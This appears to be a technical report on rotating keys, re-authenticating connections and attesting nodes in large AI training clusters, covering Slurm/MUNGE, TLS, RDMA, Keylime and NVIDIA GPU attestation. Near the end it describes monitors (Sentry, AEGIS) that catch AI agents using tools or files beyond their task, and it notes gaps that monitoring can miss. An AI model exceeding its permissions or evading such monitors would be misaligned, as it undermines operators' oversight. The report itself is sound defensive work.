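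Experts disagreed about whether sites should rotate their keys after the February 2026 flaw in MUNGE. Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance windows and regenerate their keys after patching. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, agreed but warned that sites would have to stop MUNGE on the whole cluster, which affects running jobs that need to authenticate. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, advised against rotation for sites that patched promptly and wrote that there was no mechanism for rotating keys safely while a cluster is operating. An administrator in the same discussion had postponed rotation until the next regular maintenance.

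Wickberg's advice is reasonable if nobody knew of the flaw before the announcement. Patching doesn't help if someone had already read the key, because the old key still works. For a cluster that holds valuable model weights, it is safer to patch at once and rotate the key at the next opportunity.

Restarting MUNGE can disrupt jobs even when the key stays the same. Griebel (2026), in *Restarting slurmd kills still-running jobs*, reported that restarting MUNGE after the update brought down Slurm's program on many compute nodes. The users' processes kept running, but when the administrators restarted Slurm's program, it treated those processes as strays, killed them and put the jobs back in the queue. Other administrators updated 700 and more than 5,000 nodes without trouble, and nobody in the discussion found the cause. The site's configuration probably explains the difference, so an operator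 should try a restart on a few nodes with test jobs before a month-long run begins.

Slurm's own plugin comes closest to a proper overlap. Since version 24.05 it can read a file called slurm.jwks, which holds several keys, each with its own identifier and, optionally, an expiry date. One key can be marked as the default. SchedMD states that operators can apply key changes in this file with "scontrol reconfigure" instead of restarting the whole cluster at once. An operator can follow the four steps by adding the new key without the default mark, moving the mark once every host has the file, and later deleting the old key.

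SchedMD doesn't state whether running jobs survive this. When Nielsen (2024), in *How to get started with auth/slurm?*, asked whether updating the file could break the daemons on the nodes, SchedMD's support engineer recommended changing the active key and reconfiguring, and quoted the documentation. That advice leaves out the first step and is safe only if every host already has the new key. Slurm itself doesn't distribute the file, even on clusters where it distributes the other configuration files, because the file is equivalent to a password.

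From version 23.11, the reconfigure command also restarts the controller, as Ole (2024) noted on Slurm's mailing list. This doesn't normally affect running ranks, since they don't need the controller to train. The documentation therefore gives good reason to expect a training job to survive a rotation with slurm.jwks, but doesn't guarantee it, and the only way to be sure is to rehearse the rotation on a test cluster.

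A site that uses MUNGE has to switch to the plugin between runs to get this benefit, because SchedMD tells administrators to drain the cluster of jobs and stop all Slurm daemons before changing the authentication type.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, automates the rotation in Charmed HPC, its packaged version of a Slurm cluster. According to Canonical's *Key rotation*, an administrator runs one command, and the controller generates a new key, adds it to its own slurm.jwks file beside the old one and reconfigures. The other hosts then replace their old key with the new one and reload. When all have done so, the controller deletes the old key and reconfigures again.

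Only the controller holds both keys in this sequence. Until the rotation finishes, a compute node with the new key and one with the old key can't check each other's credentials. This matters because Slurm's programs contact each other directly, for instance to pass on the order to start a job's ranks. Whichever key the controller signs with, nodes that hold only the other one will also reject its messages. This may be why Canonical's *Manage Slurm* tells administrators that rotation requires downtime, which varies with the number of nodes, and refers them to Slurm's instructions for emptying a cluster before maintenance. Keeping both keys on the nodes for 13 minutes would prevent most of these failures.

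AWS requires customers to end all jobs and reduce every group of compute nodes to zero before rotating the cluster secret in PCS. The rotation takes a few minutes. AWS says the shutdown prevents authentication conflicts between the old and new secrets. Customers can schedule rotations, but they still have to empty the cluster by hand each time.

Charmed HPC has no overlap between old and new keys for web tokens either. The controller replaces its token key in one step, and the accounting database's web interface is unavailable until the database also has the new key. Slurm supports only one signing key for the tokens it makes itself. This rarely affects training jobs, because they seldom use these tokens.

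### Certificate roots and fabric keys

Programs that use certificates keep a list of the authorities they trust, known as roots, and during a replacement that list holds both the old root and the new one. The operator adds the new root everywhere, has the issuer sign with it, waits for the old certificates to expire and then removes the old root. Only the issuer holds the private key, so a compromised node can't make certificates for others, and the operator doesn't have to change the root after every break-in on a node.

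SPIRE replaces its signing certificates automatically, publishing each new one to its agents before using it. A signing certificate lasts one day by default, so a 30-day run goes through at least 29 replacements. Training processes that stay connected to the agent receive the updated list of signing certificates together with their own certificates.

Replacing a root certificate can break programs that read their list of trusted roots only once. Many operators build this list into the container image, the package of software from which each rank starts. If the storage service moves to a new root on day 12, a job that started from an older image can't verify the service when it next opens a connection, and its checkpoint fails. Cross-signing avoids this. The old authority signs a certificate for the new one, so programs that know only the old root accept the new certificates for as long as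 the old root is valid.

The keys in InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, have little in common with the others. A partition key is a 16-bit number that labels a group of ports. It travels unencrypted in every packet, and network adapters discard packets whose number doesn't match their own table. Every member of the partition knows the number, so it works more as a group label than as a secret. The subnet manager, the program that configures the network, can add a second number to each table while the job runs, but a connection keeps using the entry the software chose when opening it. The ranks therefore stay in the old partition until they reconnect, and the operator has to wait for a restart before removing the old number.

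The management key protects the ports' settings. Each port stores one 64-bit value, and the subnet manager has to include it in any request to change that port. If the value is zero, the port doesn't check the key. Data packets don't carry this key, so the subnet manager can replace it port by port without disturbing the training traffic, as long as it keeps both the old and new values until it has finished. Any standby manager also needs the new key to take over after a failure.

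### When someone has stolen the key

An overlap is safe as long as no attacker has the old key. After a theft, the attacker can forge credentials until the last node stops accepting that key, which happens at minute 33 in the worked example. An attacker needs far less time than that, because one accepted credential is enough to start a program on another node as root.

The operator can skip the overlap and replace the old key with the new one in a single pass. The cluster is then split between the two keys until the last node drops the old one at minute 10. The ranks can keep training, since their traffic over the fabric doesn't use the key, but Slurm's controller loses contact with some of the nodes. By default, it marks a node as down after 300 seconds without a response and ends the job running there, unless the user asked it not to. A ten-minute pass could therefore kill the training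 job after five minutes. The operator can reduce this risk by raising the 300-second timeout first.

An emergency is more disruptive with certificates. If someone steals the private key of SPIRE's authority, the operator can't wait 71 minutes, let alone 36 hours, for the old certificates to expire. Removing the root right away invalidates the certificates of all 2,000 nodes, including the ones the agents use to identify themselves to the server. All the agents then have to prove their nodes' identity again, which takes 33 minutes if they share one load balancer's address, so at least one of the half-hourly checkpoints comes due during that time.

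The operator has to cut off any node the attacker controls before sending the new key to the rest of the 2,000 nodes, or the attacker will have that key within minutes. The operator also must not send the new key over a channel that the old key protects. After the MUNGE flaw, a site couldn't know which machine, if any, had leaked the key. It had to patch every host before rotating, or a local user could have extracted the new key in the same way.

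For a cluster that runs a single training job, stopping the job may be the better choice. The operator saves a checkpoint, stops the job, replaces the key everywhere and restarts the job. If this takes half an hour, it costs 16,000 dollars, or 0.07 percent of the price of the reference run. Stopping a shared cluster is harder to justify, because it also ends the jobs of other users, some of whom may not have saved their work.

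Except in an emergency, the operator doesn't need to schedule a stop, because hardware failures already interrupt the reference run several times a day. The operator can copy the new MUNGE key to every node in advance under a different file name, then switch every node to it the next time the job goes down.

Neither method affects programs that are already running, because Slurm checks the credential only when a program starts. If the attacker used a forged credential in minute 5 to start a program on 40 other nodes, that program will still be running after the last node drops the old key. The operator has to find and remove it separately.

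## Re-authenticating connections that are already open

Network connections, like programs that Slurm has already started, usually continue after the credential used to start them expires. In the reference run, if a training process connects to a server at launch and stays connected, the server receives only the first one-hour certificate, however often the process renews it.

### What each kind of connection checks

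TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. In a mutually authenticated TLS connection, both sides present certificates during an opening exchange called the handshake, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. They also agree on temporary keys for the traffic that follows. Those keys have no expiry date, so the connection stays open after the certificates expire unless one of the programs checks the expiry date and closes it.

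NVIDIA's *Rotate Transport TLS Material* describes certificate rotation for a group of services that route requests to GPU workloads. The services check for a new certificate every 30 seconds and use it for new handshakes, but they leave established connections open. Removing a trusted root doesn't affect a running process either, so NVIDIA tells operators to restart the process to revoke a root in an emergency.

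gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, can run over TLS. According to gRPC's *Keepalive*, a server sets no limit on the age of a connection by default. It does send a ping every two hours and closes the connection if no reply comes within 20 seconds, but an attacker's program can answer a ping as well as any other. Some services also check a token on every call. An expired token then blocks the next call, though a streaming call already in progress may continue.

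A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. By default, Lustre, which is common on supercomputers, lets any machine that can reach its servers mount the file system. An operator can instead require a shared key, which the servers accept only from certain address ranges, according to the Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption*. The weakest setting that protects messages from alteration covers only commands, while two others also cover file contents, including a training job's checkpoints.

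Mounting with a key creates a security context, a set of temporary keys for the messages that follow. With a shared key, the context expires after seven days by default, and the client builds a new one from the same key, so a node that still has the key passes this check every time.

Credential expiry usually doesn't affect open connections. Kerberos is the main exception, because its contexts normally expire with the ticket. Red Hat's *If a Kerberos-TGT from one user expires* describes an old Linux release on which one user's expired ticket cut off other users from a mounted NFS file system (NFS is a simpler network file system that also supports Kerberos). Kornievskaia's *gss context cache and nfsv4* (2016) notes that an NFS server may also expire a context at any time by returning an error, and the client then has to create a new one. Deleting the ticket on the node is less effective because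 it leaves the context in the operating system's kernel, according to the same mailing-list thread.

When a GSS context expired during a Lustre mount, the server could keep using it for its own requests to the client, which had already deleted it. Buisson's *LU-17317 gss* fixes this by making the server discard the expired context and create a new one.

The other two kinds of connection carry the training traffic itself. Ranks using NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, first find each other over ordinary TCP connections, known as the bootstrap. One rank generates an ID containing its network address and a random 64-bit number. The training framework passes the ID to the other ranks through its key-value store, and they connect to that address and send the number back. NCCL rejects connections with the wrong number, which mainly catches ranks that have reached the wrong job. The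 number travels unencrypted, and anyone who can read the key-value store can copy it. If the operator sets the address by hand, NCCL replaces the random number with a constant from its public source code.

Once connected, the ranks use the bootstrap to set up RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine's network adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. RDMA traffic runs over a channel called a queue pair. To open one, two ranks exchange their addresses, queue pair numbers and starting sequence numbers, plus a 32-bit key for each region of memory that the other side may access. The adapter checks these values and the partition number on every incoming packet. All of them are sent unencrypted, and none identifies a user or a program.

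MPI, the message-passing standard used by much scientific software, has the same weakness. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, a talk about the supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Prout (2024) states that MPI frameworks neither encrypt data nor authenticate peer ranks, and that attempts to add security have had little adoption. The laboratory had offered its own users cryptographic tools, but few used them.

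One system uses a firewall on each machine to pass every new TCP or UDP connection to a program that finds out which user owns the process at each end. The firewall allows the connection if both processes belong to the same user, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's group. Most RDMA software sets up its queue pairs over TCP, so the firewall controls most RDMA traffic too. Programs that use InfiniBand's low-level interface directly can bypass it. The firewall doesn't recheck established connections.

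This works well for the laboratory's purpose of keeping users apart, but all the ranks of a training job run as the same user, so the firewall lets them all connect to each other. An attacker with root access to a node could also give a false answer about who owns a process there.

| Connection | Check at set-up | Later checks | Effect of an expired credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS or gRPC with certificates on both sides | Both certificates and private keys | A code on each message, made with the connection's own keys | None, unless a program closes the connection |
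| Lustre mount with a shared key | The key and the client's address | The same key, every seven days by default | None while the node has the key |
| Lustre or NFS mount with Kerberos | The user's ticket | A ticket again, when the context expires | Access normally ends |
| NCCL bootstrap | A number that all ranks of the job share | None | There is no credential to expire |
| RDMA queue pair | None beyond the exchange of numbers | Those numbers, on every packet | There is no credential to expire |

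### New keys and new proof of identity

Rekeying replaces the keys that encrypt a connection, but it doesn't verify again who is at the other end. Most protocols for long-lived connections can rekey without interrupting traffic, but few can re-authenticate without interrupting it.

TLS 1.3 can replace the keys on an open connection without re-authenticating either side. Its built-in key update, described in the Internet Engineering Task Force's revised specification, RFC 9846, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (July 2026), computes each new key from the old one. The update involves no certificate, and anyone who copied the old key can compute the new one too.

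Tschofenig, Tüxen and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Key Update for Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3*, propose a stronger update, which the IETF's TLS working group has adopted as a draft. The two sides repeat the handshake's key exchange in three short messages while the connection stays open. An attacker who copied the old keys can then no longer follow the traffic just by listening, but one who can also alter the traffic could replace those messages and stay in control. Tschofenig and colleagues therefore pair the update with a proof of identity tied to the new keys. Even then, the update restores confidentiality only if the attacker has lost access to both machines, so it can't help with a compromised node.

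For the proof itself, there is a finished standard from 2022, RFC 9261. Sullivan, in *Exported Authenticators in TLS*, defines messages with which either side can prove an identity at any time after the handshake:

1. The server sends the client a request containing a value that has not appeared before on this connection and that the client can't predict.
2. The client returns its current certificate, a signature made with the private key, and a code computed from secrets of this particular connection.
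3. The server checks all of these and validates the certificate as it would in a new handshake.

An attacker who briefly had the private key can't prepare answers in advance, because the value is unpredictable. The proof is tied to the connection's secrets, so a proof made on one connection fails on another. It also fails if a proxy between the two sides ends the TLS connection and opens its own, as some load balancers do.

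The standard leaves the application to carry the messages, track when the last proof took place and close the connection if a proof fails, because TLS itself takes no action. A storage client or job coordinator therefore gets this protection only if its developers build it in.

TLS 1.3 also lets a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake. Rosomakho and Reddy (2026), in *Certificate Update in TLS 1.3*, point out that this is forbidden in HTTP/2, which gRPC uses, and in QUIC, a newer transport protocol. They propose a message that carries a renewed certificate over an open connection. The new certificate must have the same subject, issuer and extensions as the old one, so only the key and the dates can differ. As of June 2026, no working group had adopted the proposal.

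In *TLS 1.3 Certificate Update*, the slides for an earlier presentation of the idea, Rosomakho and Reddy argue that an expired certificate is as risky on an open connection as on a new one. They note that mobile network standards already require re-validation on long-lived connections. Under their proposal, the certificate's owner decides whether to send an update. An attacker whose identity the issuer has refused would not send one, so the other side still has to close the connection when the old certificate expires.

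*Continuous Security Certificate Rotation on a Mutually Authenticated Network Connection* (2023), a short technical disclosure, describes a stricter design. Either side can demand re-authentication, and the session ends if the attempt fails or either certificate expires. Connections would survive hourly certificate changes only as long as the issuer kept renewing the certificates.

TLS runs in software between two programs, and RDMA traffic bypasses it. Four other methods can encrypt traffic in the network adapter or the switch.

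| Method | What it protects | How it changes keys | What proves identity again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec (IEEE standard, 2006) | Each link between neighboring devices | One device on the link distributes a new key | A new network login; rekeying proves only that a device holds the link's long-term key |
| IPsec (IETF standard) | Traffic between two hosts or sites | The hosts agree on new keys within their existing association | A new association, built from scratch |
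| PSP (Google, published in 2022) | Single connections between programs | The adapter changes its master key and the programs exchange new connection keys | The separate channel over which the programs exchange keys, such as TLS |
| Ultra Ethernet transport security (specification 1.0, 2025) | RDMA traffic within a group of nodes | The group receives a new key | The service that gives out the group's key |

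MACsec can rekey a link often without checking whether the node has been compromised. Its original design numbers packets with a 32-bit counter, and the numbers must not repeat under the same key. A link of 400 gigabits per second that carries 4,096-byte packets uses up the counter in about six minutes, so it would change its key more than 7,000 times over 30 days. A compromised node would receive every new key. A later version has a 64-bit counter and needs far fewer changes.

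Ultra Ethernet is an industry effort to adapt Ethernet to AI and scientific clusters. When its nodes share a group key, each node derives its own traffic keys from the group key. Any member can therefore derive the other members' keys too, much as any host with the MUNGE key can make credentials for any user. The encryption keeps outsiders out, but it can't show which member sent a packet.

Encryption makes every packet longer. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, or 0.8 percent of a 4,096-byte packet, and PSP adds about 40 bytes, or 1 percent. Slowing the whole reference run by 1 percent would cost about 230,000 dollars. The loss from longer packets should be smaller, because ranks spend only part of each step waiting for the network, but slow encryption hardware could cause a larger loss.

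Encrypting in software would take far more processing power. At roughly 5 gigabytes a second per processor core, one 400-gigabit adapter would occupy ten cores, and a node with eight adapters would need 80. The data would also have to pass through the processor, whereas RDMA can send it straight from an accelerator's memory to the adapter. Encrypting fabric traffic is therefore practical only in the adapters or switches. It is probably most useful when a job spans several sites, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may intercept traffic between data centers that train one model together.

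### When to re-authenticate storage and control connections

Re-authentication can cut off a compromised node only after the issuer refuses to renew the node's credential, so the times below start at the refusal, not the break-in.

A storage or control connection usually belongs to one node, and the server can close it without stopping the other ranks. The simplest method is to set a maximum connection age, after which the client has to reconnect and present its current certificate. Suppose the issuer refuses a node whose certificate has a time L left. The node can open new connections until L runs out, and the last of them can stay open for the maximum age A. gRPC then allows a grace period G for calls in progress. According to gRPC's *keepalive*, the package for the Go language varies A at random by up to 10 percent so that connections don't all close at once. The refused node keeps access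 for at most

L + 1.1A + G.

With a one-hour certificate, a maximum age of one hour and a grace period of five minutes, the total is 60 + 66 + 5 = 131 minutes. If all 2,000 nodes connected at launch, they would reconnect over 12 minutes, at fewer than three a second.

The grace period also defaults to infinity, so an operator who sets only the age lets a refused node keep a streaming call open until the job ends. If the grace period is short, the server may cut off a legitimate upload, and any data the client hasn't sent yet is lost. The grace period should therefore be longer than the slowest normal checkpoint write, or the client should be able to resume an interrupted write.

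A server that closes each connection when the client's certificate expires does better, with a limit of 60 minutes. This needs extra server code, and clients have to reconnect shortly before expiry to avoid an interruption.

Lustre is harder to handle this way because a node can't cleanly unmount a file system while training processes have files open on it. With Kerberos and one-day tickets, a refused node keeps access for up to 24 hours. With a shared key, it keeps access until the operator replaces the key or stops accepting it from the node's address.

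### When to re-authenticate the fabric

To replace their queue pairs without stalling the job, the ranks need a moment when none of them is waiting for data. There is one between any two training steps, but the best time is just after a checkpoint, because if a node then fails the check and the job has to restart, almost no work is lost. The sequence would be as follows:

1. The ranks finish a step and save a checkpoint.
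2. Each node opens a new, mutually authenticated TLS connection to a coordinator and presents its current certificate.
3. The coordinator passes the details for new queue pairs only to nodes that pass.
4. The ranks close their old queue pairs, open the new ones and resume training.

NCCL and MPI don't re-authenticate open connections on their own, so the operator would have to build this. If the pause to re-authenticate takes 30 seconds, it costs 267 dollars in the reference run. Pausing at all 1,440 checkpoints would cost 384,000 dollars, or 1.7 percent of the price of the run. Pausing once a day would cost 8,000 dollars.

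The operator can avoid most of the pause by leaving the queue pairs open. Each node proves its identity to the coordinator over a separate connection while training continues, and the other nodes close their queue pairs to any node that fails the check. The coordinator has to know which queue pairs belong to which node, and the job has to be able to rebuild its group of ranks without the removed node. This design seems better for frequent checks, though it takes more engineering.

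Re-authenticating at a restart adds no overhead, since the ranks have to reconnect anyway. The same is true when a replacement node joins and the whole group reconnects, provided the operator checks every member and not just the new node. Restarts in the reference run come every 5.2 hours on average, but at irregular intervals. If the failures are independent, about 10 percent of the gaps between restarts last longer than 12 hours, and about 1 percent last longer than a day.

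Partial restarts weaken this method. Suppose a restart affects only a group of 100 nodes, as in the design Salpekar and colleagues tested at a larger scale, and only those nodes authenticate again. Each group would then re-authenticate only every 4.3 days on average.

| Choice in the reference run | How long a refused node keeps access |
|---|---|
| gRPC with default settings | Until the job ends |
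| gRPC with a maximum age of 1 hour and 5 minutes' grace | Up to 131 minutes |
| Connections that close when the certificate expires | Up to 60 minutes |
| Lustre with one-day Kerberos tickets | Up to 24 hours |
| Lustre with a shared key | Until the operator acts or the job ends |
| Fabric, no re-authentication | Until the job ends |
| Fabric, at every checkpoint | Up to 90 minutes |
| Fabric, at one checkpoint a day | Up to 25 hours |
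| Fabric, at every full restart | About 6 hours on average, with no limit |
| Fabric, at restarts of 100-node groups | More than 4 days on average, with no limit |

The times for the fabric include up to an hour when the node's last certificate is still valid. For a node refused at the end of day 3, "until the job ends" means 27 days. NIST's guidance for supercomputers allows even an unlimited interval between re-authentications, so an operator could keep the defaults and still follow it.

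Re-authenticating at both restarts and checkpoints sets a firm limit, at low cost, on how long a refused node can keep its access to the fabric. The job re-authenticates all nodes at every full restart, or at the next checkpoint if 12 hours pass without one. In the reference run, this would happen about 15 times in 30 days and cost about 4,000 dollars. A refused node would lose access to the fabric after at most 13.5 hours.

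## Checking that a node is still trustworthy after launch

An issuer needs evidence about a machine before it can refuse credentials to a compromised node. The two main sources are attestation and monitoring. In attestation, the node's hardware signs a report of the firmware and software it has started. A monitor can instead watch what the node does while the job runs, preferably from outside the node's operating system.

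### How attestation works

Most servers contain a TPM, the security chip that SPIRE can also use to identify a node. The chip has registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. A measurement is a hash, or short fingerprint, of a piece of firmware or software. To record one, the chip combines it with the register's current value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

When a server starts, its firmware measures the boot loader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. The combined result depends on every measurement so far and on their order, and only a reboot resets it. The server also keeps a readable log of each step.

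Keylime is the main open-source system for checking these measurements remotely. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the exchange:

1. The verifier, a server outside the job, sends the node a fresh random value and a list of registers.
2. The TPM signs the random value and the contents of those registers with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The node returns the signed report together with its logs.
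4. The verifier checks the signature against the key it has on record for that node, then recalculates the registers from the logs. A mismatch means that the logs are incomplete or altered.
5. The verifier compares the log entries with its policy, which lists the acceptable values.

The random value stops an attacker from replaying a report that the node signed before the break-in. The key stops another machine from answering in the node's place. Keylime uses certificates from the chip's manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a real TPM.

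Accelerators have a similar mechanism. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of its recent GPUs has a private signing key fused into the chip at the factory. An attestation service compares the GPU's signed report and measurements from the server's main processor with reference values. The job receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after this check. This is part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system can't read it.

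| Evidence | What it covers | When the measurement happens |
|---|---|---|
| TPM, boot registers | Firmware, boot loader, kernel | At boot |
| TPM with file measurement | Programs, libraries, kernel modules | When the node runs or loads each file |
| Main processor's report | The software that a protected virtual machine started with | When the virtual machine starts |
| Accelerator's report | The accelerator's firmware and settings; on some eight-GPU servers, also the switches between the GPUs | Mostly when the accelerator starts |

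### Why a check at launch says little about day 20

If the verifier repeats the boot check on day 20, the random value is new, but the registers still contain what the server measured when it booted. If an attacker took over the running kernel on day 12, those measurements did not change, so the node still passes.

The repeated check catches a node that has rebooted with different firmware or a different kernel. Keylime doesn't catch this by default, because the verifier evaluates the boot log only once and its standard policy accepts any log. An operator who relies on the boot log has to change both settings.

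A reboot makes the boot evidence current again and clears anything an attacker left only in memory. A warm restart after a hardware failure leaves the healthy servers running, but the operator could use each interruption to replace 60 nodes with freshly booted standbys. The removed nodes would then reboot and become the next standbys. At 4.6 interruptions a day, the whole cluster would go through a reboot and a full boot check in about a week. Because the job has already stopped, the operator would mainly need 60 spare nodes, or 3 percent of the cluster.

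### Measuring files during the run

Linux can continue measuring software after boot with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel hashes each program, library or kernel module before running or loading it, then adds the hash to a log and to a TPM register. Keylime's verifier repeatedly requests both and compares the log entries with the operator's allowlist of approved hashes.

The Keylime documentation (2026) gives a default interval of two seconds between checks, which would mean 1,000 checks a second in the reference run. In a newer, experimental mode, the nodes send reports themselves, every 60 seconds by default. But the verifier's documented default is to mark a node as failed after ten seconds without a report, so an operator who switches modes without changing these settings could find every healthy node marked as failed.

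One unapproved file is enough to fail a node. In the example from Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring*, the log contains 781 approved entries and one unknown script. The verifier fails the node two seconds after its last successful check and stops polling it.

Keylime's speed and overhead look acceptable, although the published tests didn't involve training jobs. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second. Measuring files didn't noticeably slow the compilation of a Linux kernel, which opens far more files than a training job does. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes using attestation to catch cheating in computer games, reports that Keylime's first check of a machine took about 12 seconds and later checks took under three.

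Hourly checks are probably frequent enough for a training job. The register never loses an entry, so an hourly check still finds a program that ran for ten seconds and then deleted itself. The interval only affects how soon the operator finds out, which takes 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. The reference run writes one or two checkpoints in that time.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Keylime's sample measurement policy skips log files, temporary files and the layered file system that containers normally use. Training jobs usually run in containers, so a verifier with this policy checks the host's software but not the training code. Operators who build their own container images can include those images in the checks, since they know the contents in advance. Even then, the sample policy measures the Python interpreter but not the scripts it reads, and most training code is in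 Python. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, reports that Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade this kind of monitoring.

### Repeating the accelerator check

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", but an operator can request another report with a new random value. A restart or the gap after a checkpoint would be a convenient time. The new report should show any changes to firmware or security settings since launch. NVIDIA has extended attestation on some eight-GPU servers to the four switches that connect the GPUs, so repeating it there also covers the paths between them.

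The accelerator's report doesn't cover the weights and gradients in its memory, so an attacker who alters only those will pass the check. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the protection also doesn't cover application flaws or the security of networks and storage. An attacker who gets in through a bug in the training code is therefore inside the protected virtual machine, and the accelerator's report will still be correct.

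In NVIDIA's published tests with a language model answering requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent, not including the effect of repeated checks. The same slowdown in training would add $230,000 to $1.7 million to the cost of the reference run, but training puts a different load on the hardware, so the real figure could fall outside that range.

### Watching the node from outside

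An attacker who controls the operating system can deceive any monitoring program that runs on it. Some servers have a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, which can watch the host from outside the host's operating system. NVIDIA's Argus software runs on such a card and reads the host's memory directly. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus reconstructs the list of running processes, network connections and loaded libraries from the kernel's data structures. It raises alerts for hidden processes and for programs that were not in the original container image, so it covers some of what Keylime's sample policy skips.

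Argus scans memory at intervals that the operator sets, so it can miss a program that starts and ends between two scans. IMA would have recorded that program if its policy covered it. Argus currently supports only x86 processors, which excludes servers built around NVIDIA's Arm processors. The operator also has to give Argus a new description of the kernel after each kernel update.

It is hard to tell how quickly such monitors detect an attack. NVIDIA (2026) advertises detection on its newest network processor as up to 1,000 times faster than other products that install nothing on the host, but an operator can't work out from that ratio how many seconds an attacker has. WAM's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Sentry, another monitor on these cards, stops an AI agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary.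 An agent's boundary is a written rule, so a violation is easier to recognize than a compromised training node.

Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. It can report firmware versions and unexpected reboots, but usually little about the running software.

Fabric telemetry, the traffic counts from network switches, is more useful for a training job than for most other work. The ranks keep exchanging data with the same peers, so a node that starts sending data somewhere new should stand out. The counts don't reveal falsified gradients, because a node sends them in the usual amount to the usual peers.

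The monitoring tools also need protection. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose NVIDIA telemetry tool was open to the internet without a login. A flaw that NVIDIA has since fixed let anyone who could reach the tool crash it and leave the operator without GPU data. If a monitor stops sending data, the operator should treat that as a warning. Network processors and management controllers have access to the host, which makes them valuable to an attacker, so the operator has to attest them too.

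### Changes in memory and abuse of permissions

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on the infrastructure a model runs on. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own account, describes a compromise that could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. According to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

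The attack works only if the attacker already has access to certain data center equipment and some protections are off. NVIDIA told CNN that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them. Two independent hardware experts found the results credible. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* shows that the company sells monitoring for this layer of AI data centers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

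The demonstration involved models that answer questions, but training nodes also keep weights in memory. Boot attestation and file measurement would not detect a change made only in memory. Argus reads kernel structures, so it probably wouldn't detect altered weights either. It can report new executable memory, a common sign of injected code, but many training frameworks also create such memory because they compile code as they run.

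Abuse of legitimate permissions can leave even less evidence, because the attacker may not need to change any software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which addresses this problem for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS records the files, network addresses and tools that an agent uses on each node and compares them with a list of what its task requires. The researchers staged four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. AEGIS checked once per second, and the median detection time was half a second because each attack began halfway between checks.

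This approach may suit training nodes well, since their use of files and the network is more predictable than an agent's. However, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't start with root access. An attacker who has compromised a node's operating system could feed the recorder false data. A node could also send false gradients while reading only its assigned training data, which would keep it within its permissions.

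| Method | Interval between checks | Time to detect an attack or complete a check | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keylime with file measurement | 2 seconds by default | Under 3 seconds for a repeated check | Not noticeable in a 2019 test |
| Keylime, experimental mode | 60 seconds by default | No published time | No published figure |
| Accelerator attestation | Usually once, at startup | No published time | 1 to 7.5 percent of throughput for confidential mode when answering requests |
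| Argus | The operator's choice | Only a relative claim | None, according to NVIDIA |
| AEGIS | 1 second by default | 0.5 seconds | 0.04 percent of processor time for the verifier; up to 28 percent on file reads in a stress test |

### False alarms

Checking 2,000 nodes every hour for 30 days takes 1.44 million checks. If one check in 100,000 wrongly fails a healthy node, the operator gets about 14 false alarms, and the chance of having none is less than one in a million. Keylime's default interval of two seconds would mean 2.6 billion checks and, at the same error rate, about 26,000 false alarms.

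Real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. If an attacker gets into one run in ten, only about one alarm in 145 is real, even if the hourly checks catch every break-in.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but many won't be. Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks, because the new files weren't on the allowlist. If an update reaches every node in the reference run, all 2,000 fail within the hour. Allowlists that update automatically reduce the problem, according to *PRA-TLS*. An operator can also block automatic updates during the run, or approve the new files before installing them.

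The simplest response to a failed check is to evict the node automatically. This adds no delay when the alarm is real, but in the reference run it also removes about 14 healthy nodes. If each removal interrupts the job, that adds about 10 percent to the 138 or so interruptions that hardware failures already cause. After an unexpected update, automatic eviction would end the job.

A second check can remove most of the random errors. If these come from network faults or an overloaded verifier, and the two checks fail independently, a healthy node fails both once in 10 billion times. About one run in 7,000 would then lose a healthy node. Repeating the check doesn't help when the cause is an unapproved file, because IMA's record of the file stays until the node reboots, and the node keeps failing until then.

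The second check should use different evidence from the first, such as a scan from the network processor. But an attack may be visible to only one of the two methods. If each method independently catches 80 percent of break-ins, only 64 percent will show up in both checks. The operator therefore shouldn't clear a node just because the second method finds nothing.

Human confirmation is the best way to handle such disagreements. Reviewing fourteen alarms in 30 days takes about seven hours, at half an hour each. If an alarm is real, the attacker keeps access during that half hour, or for much longer if nobody is on call at night. People could not review 26,000 alarms, which is another reason to prefer hourly checks.

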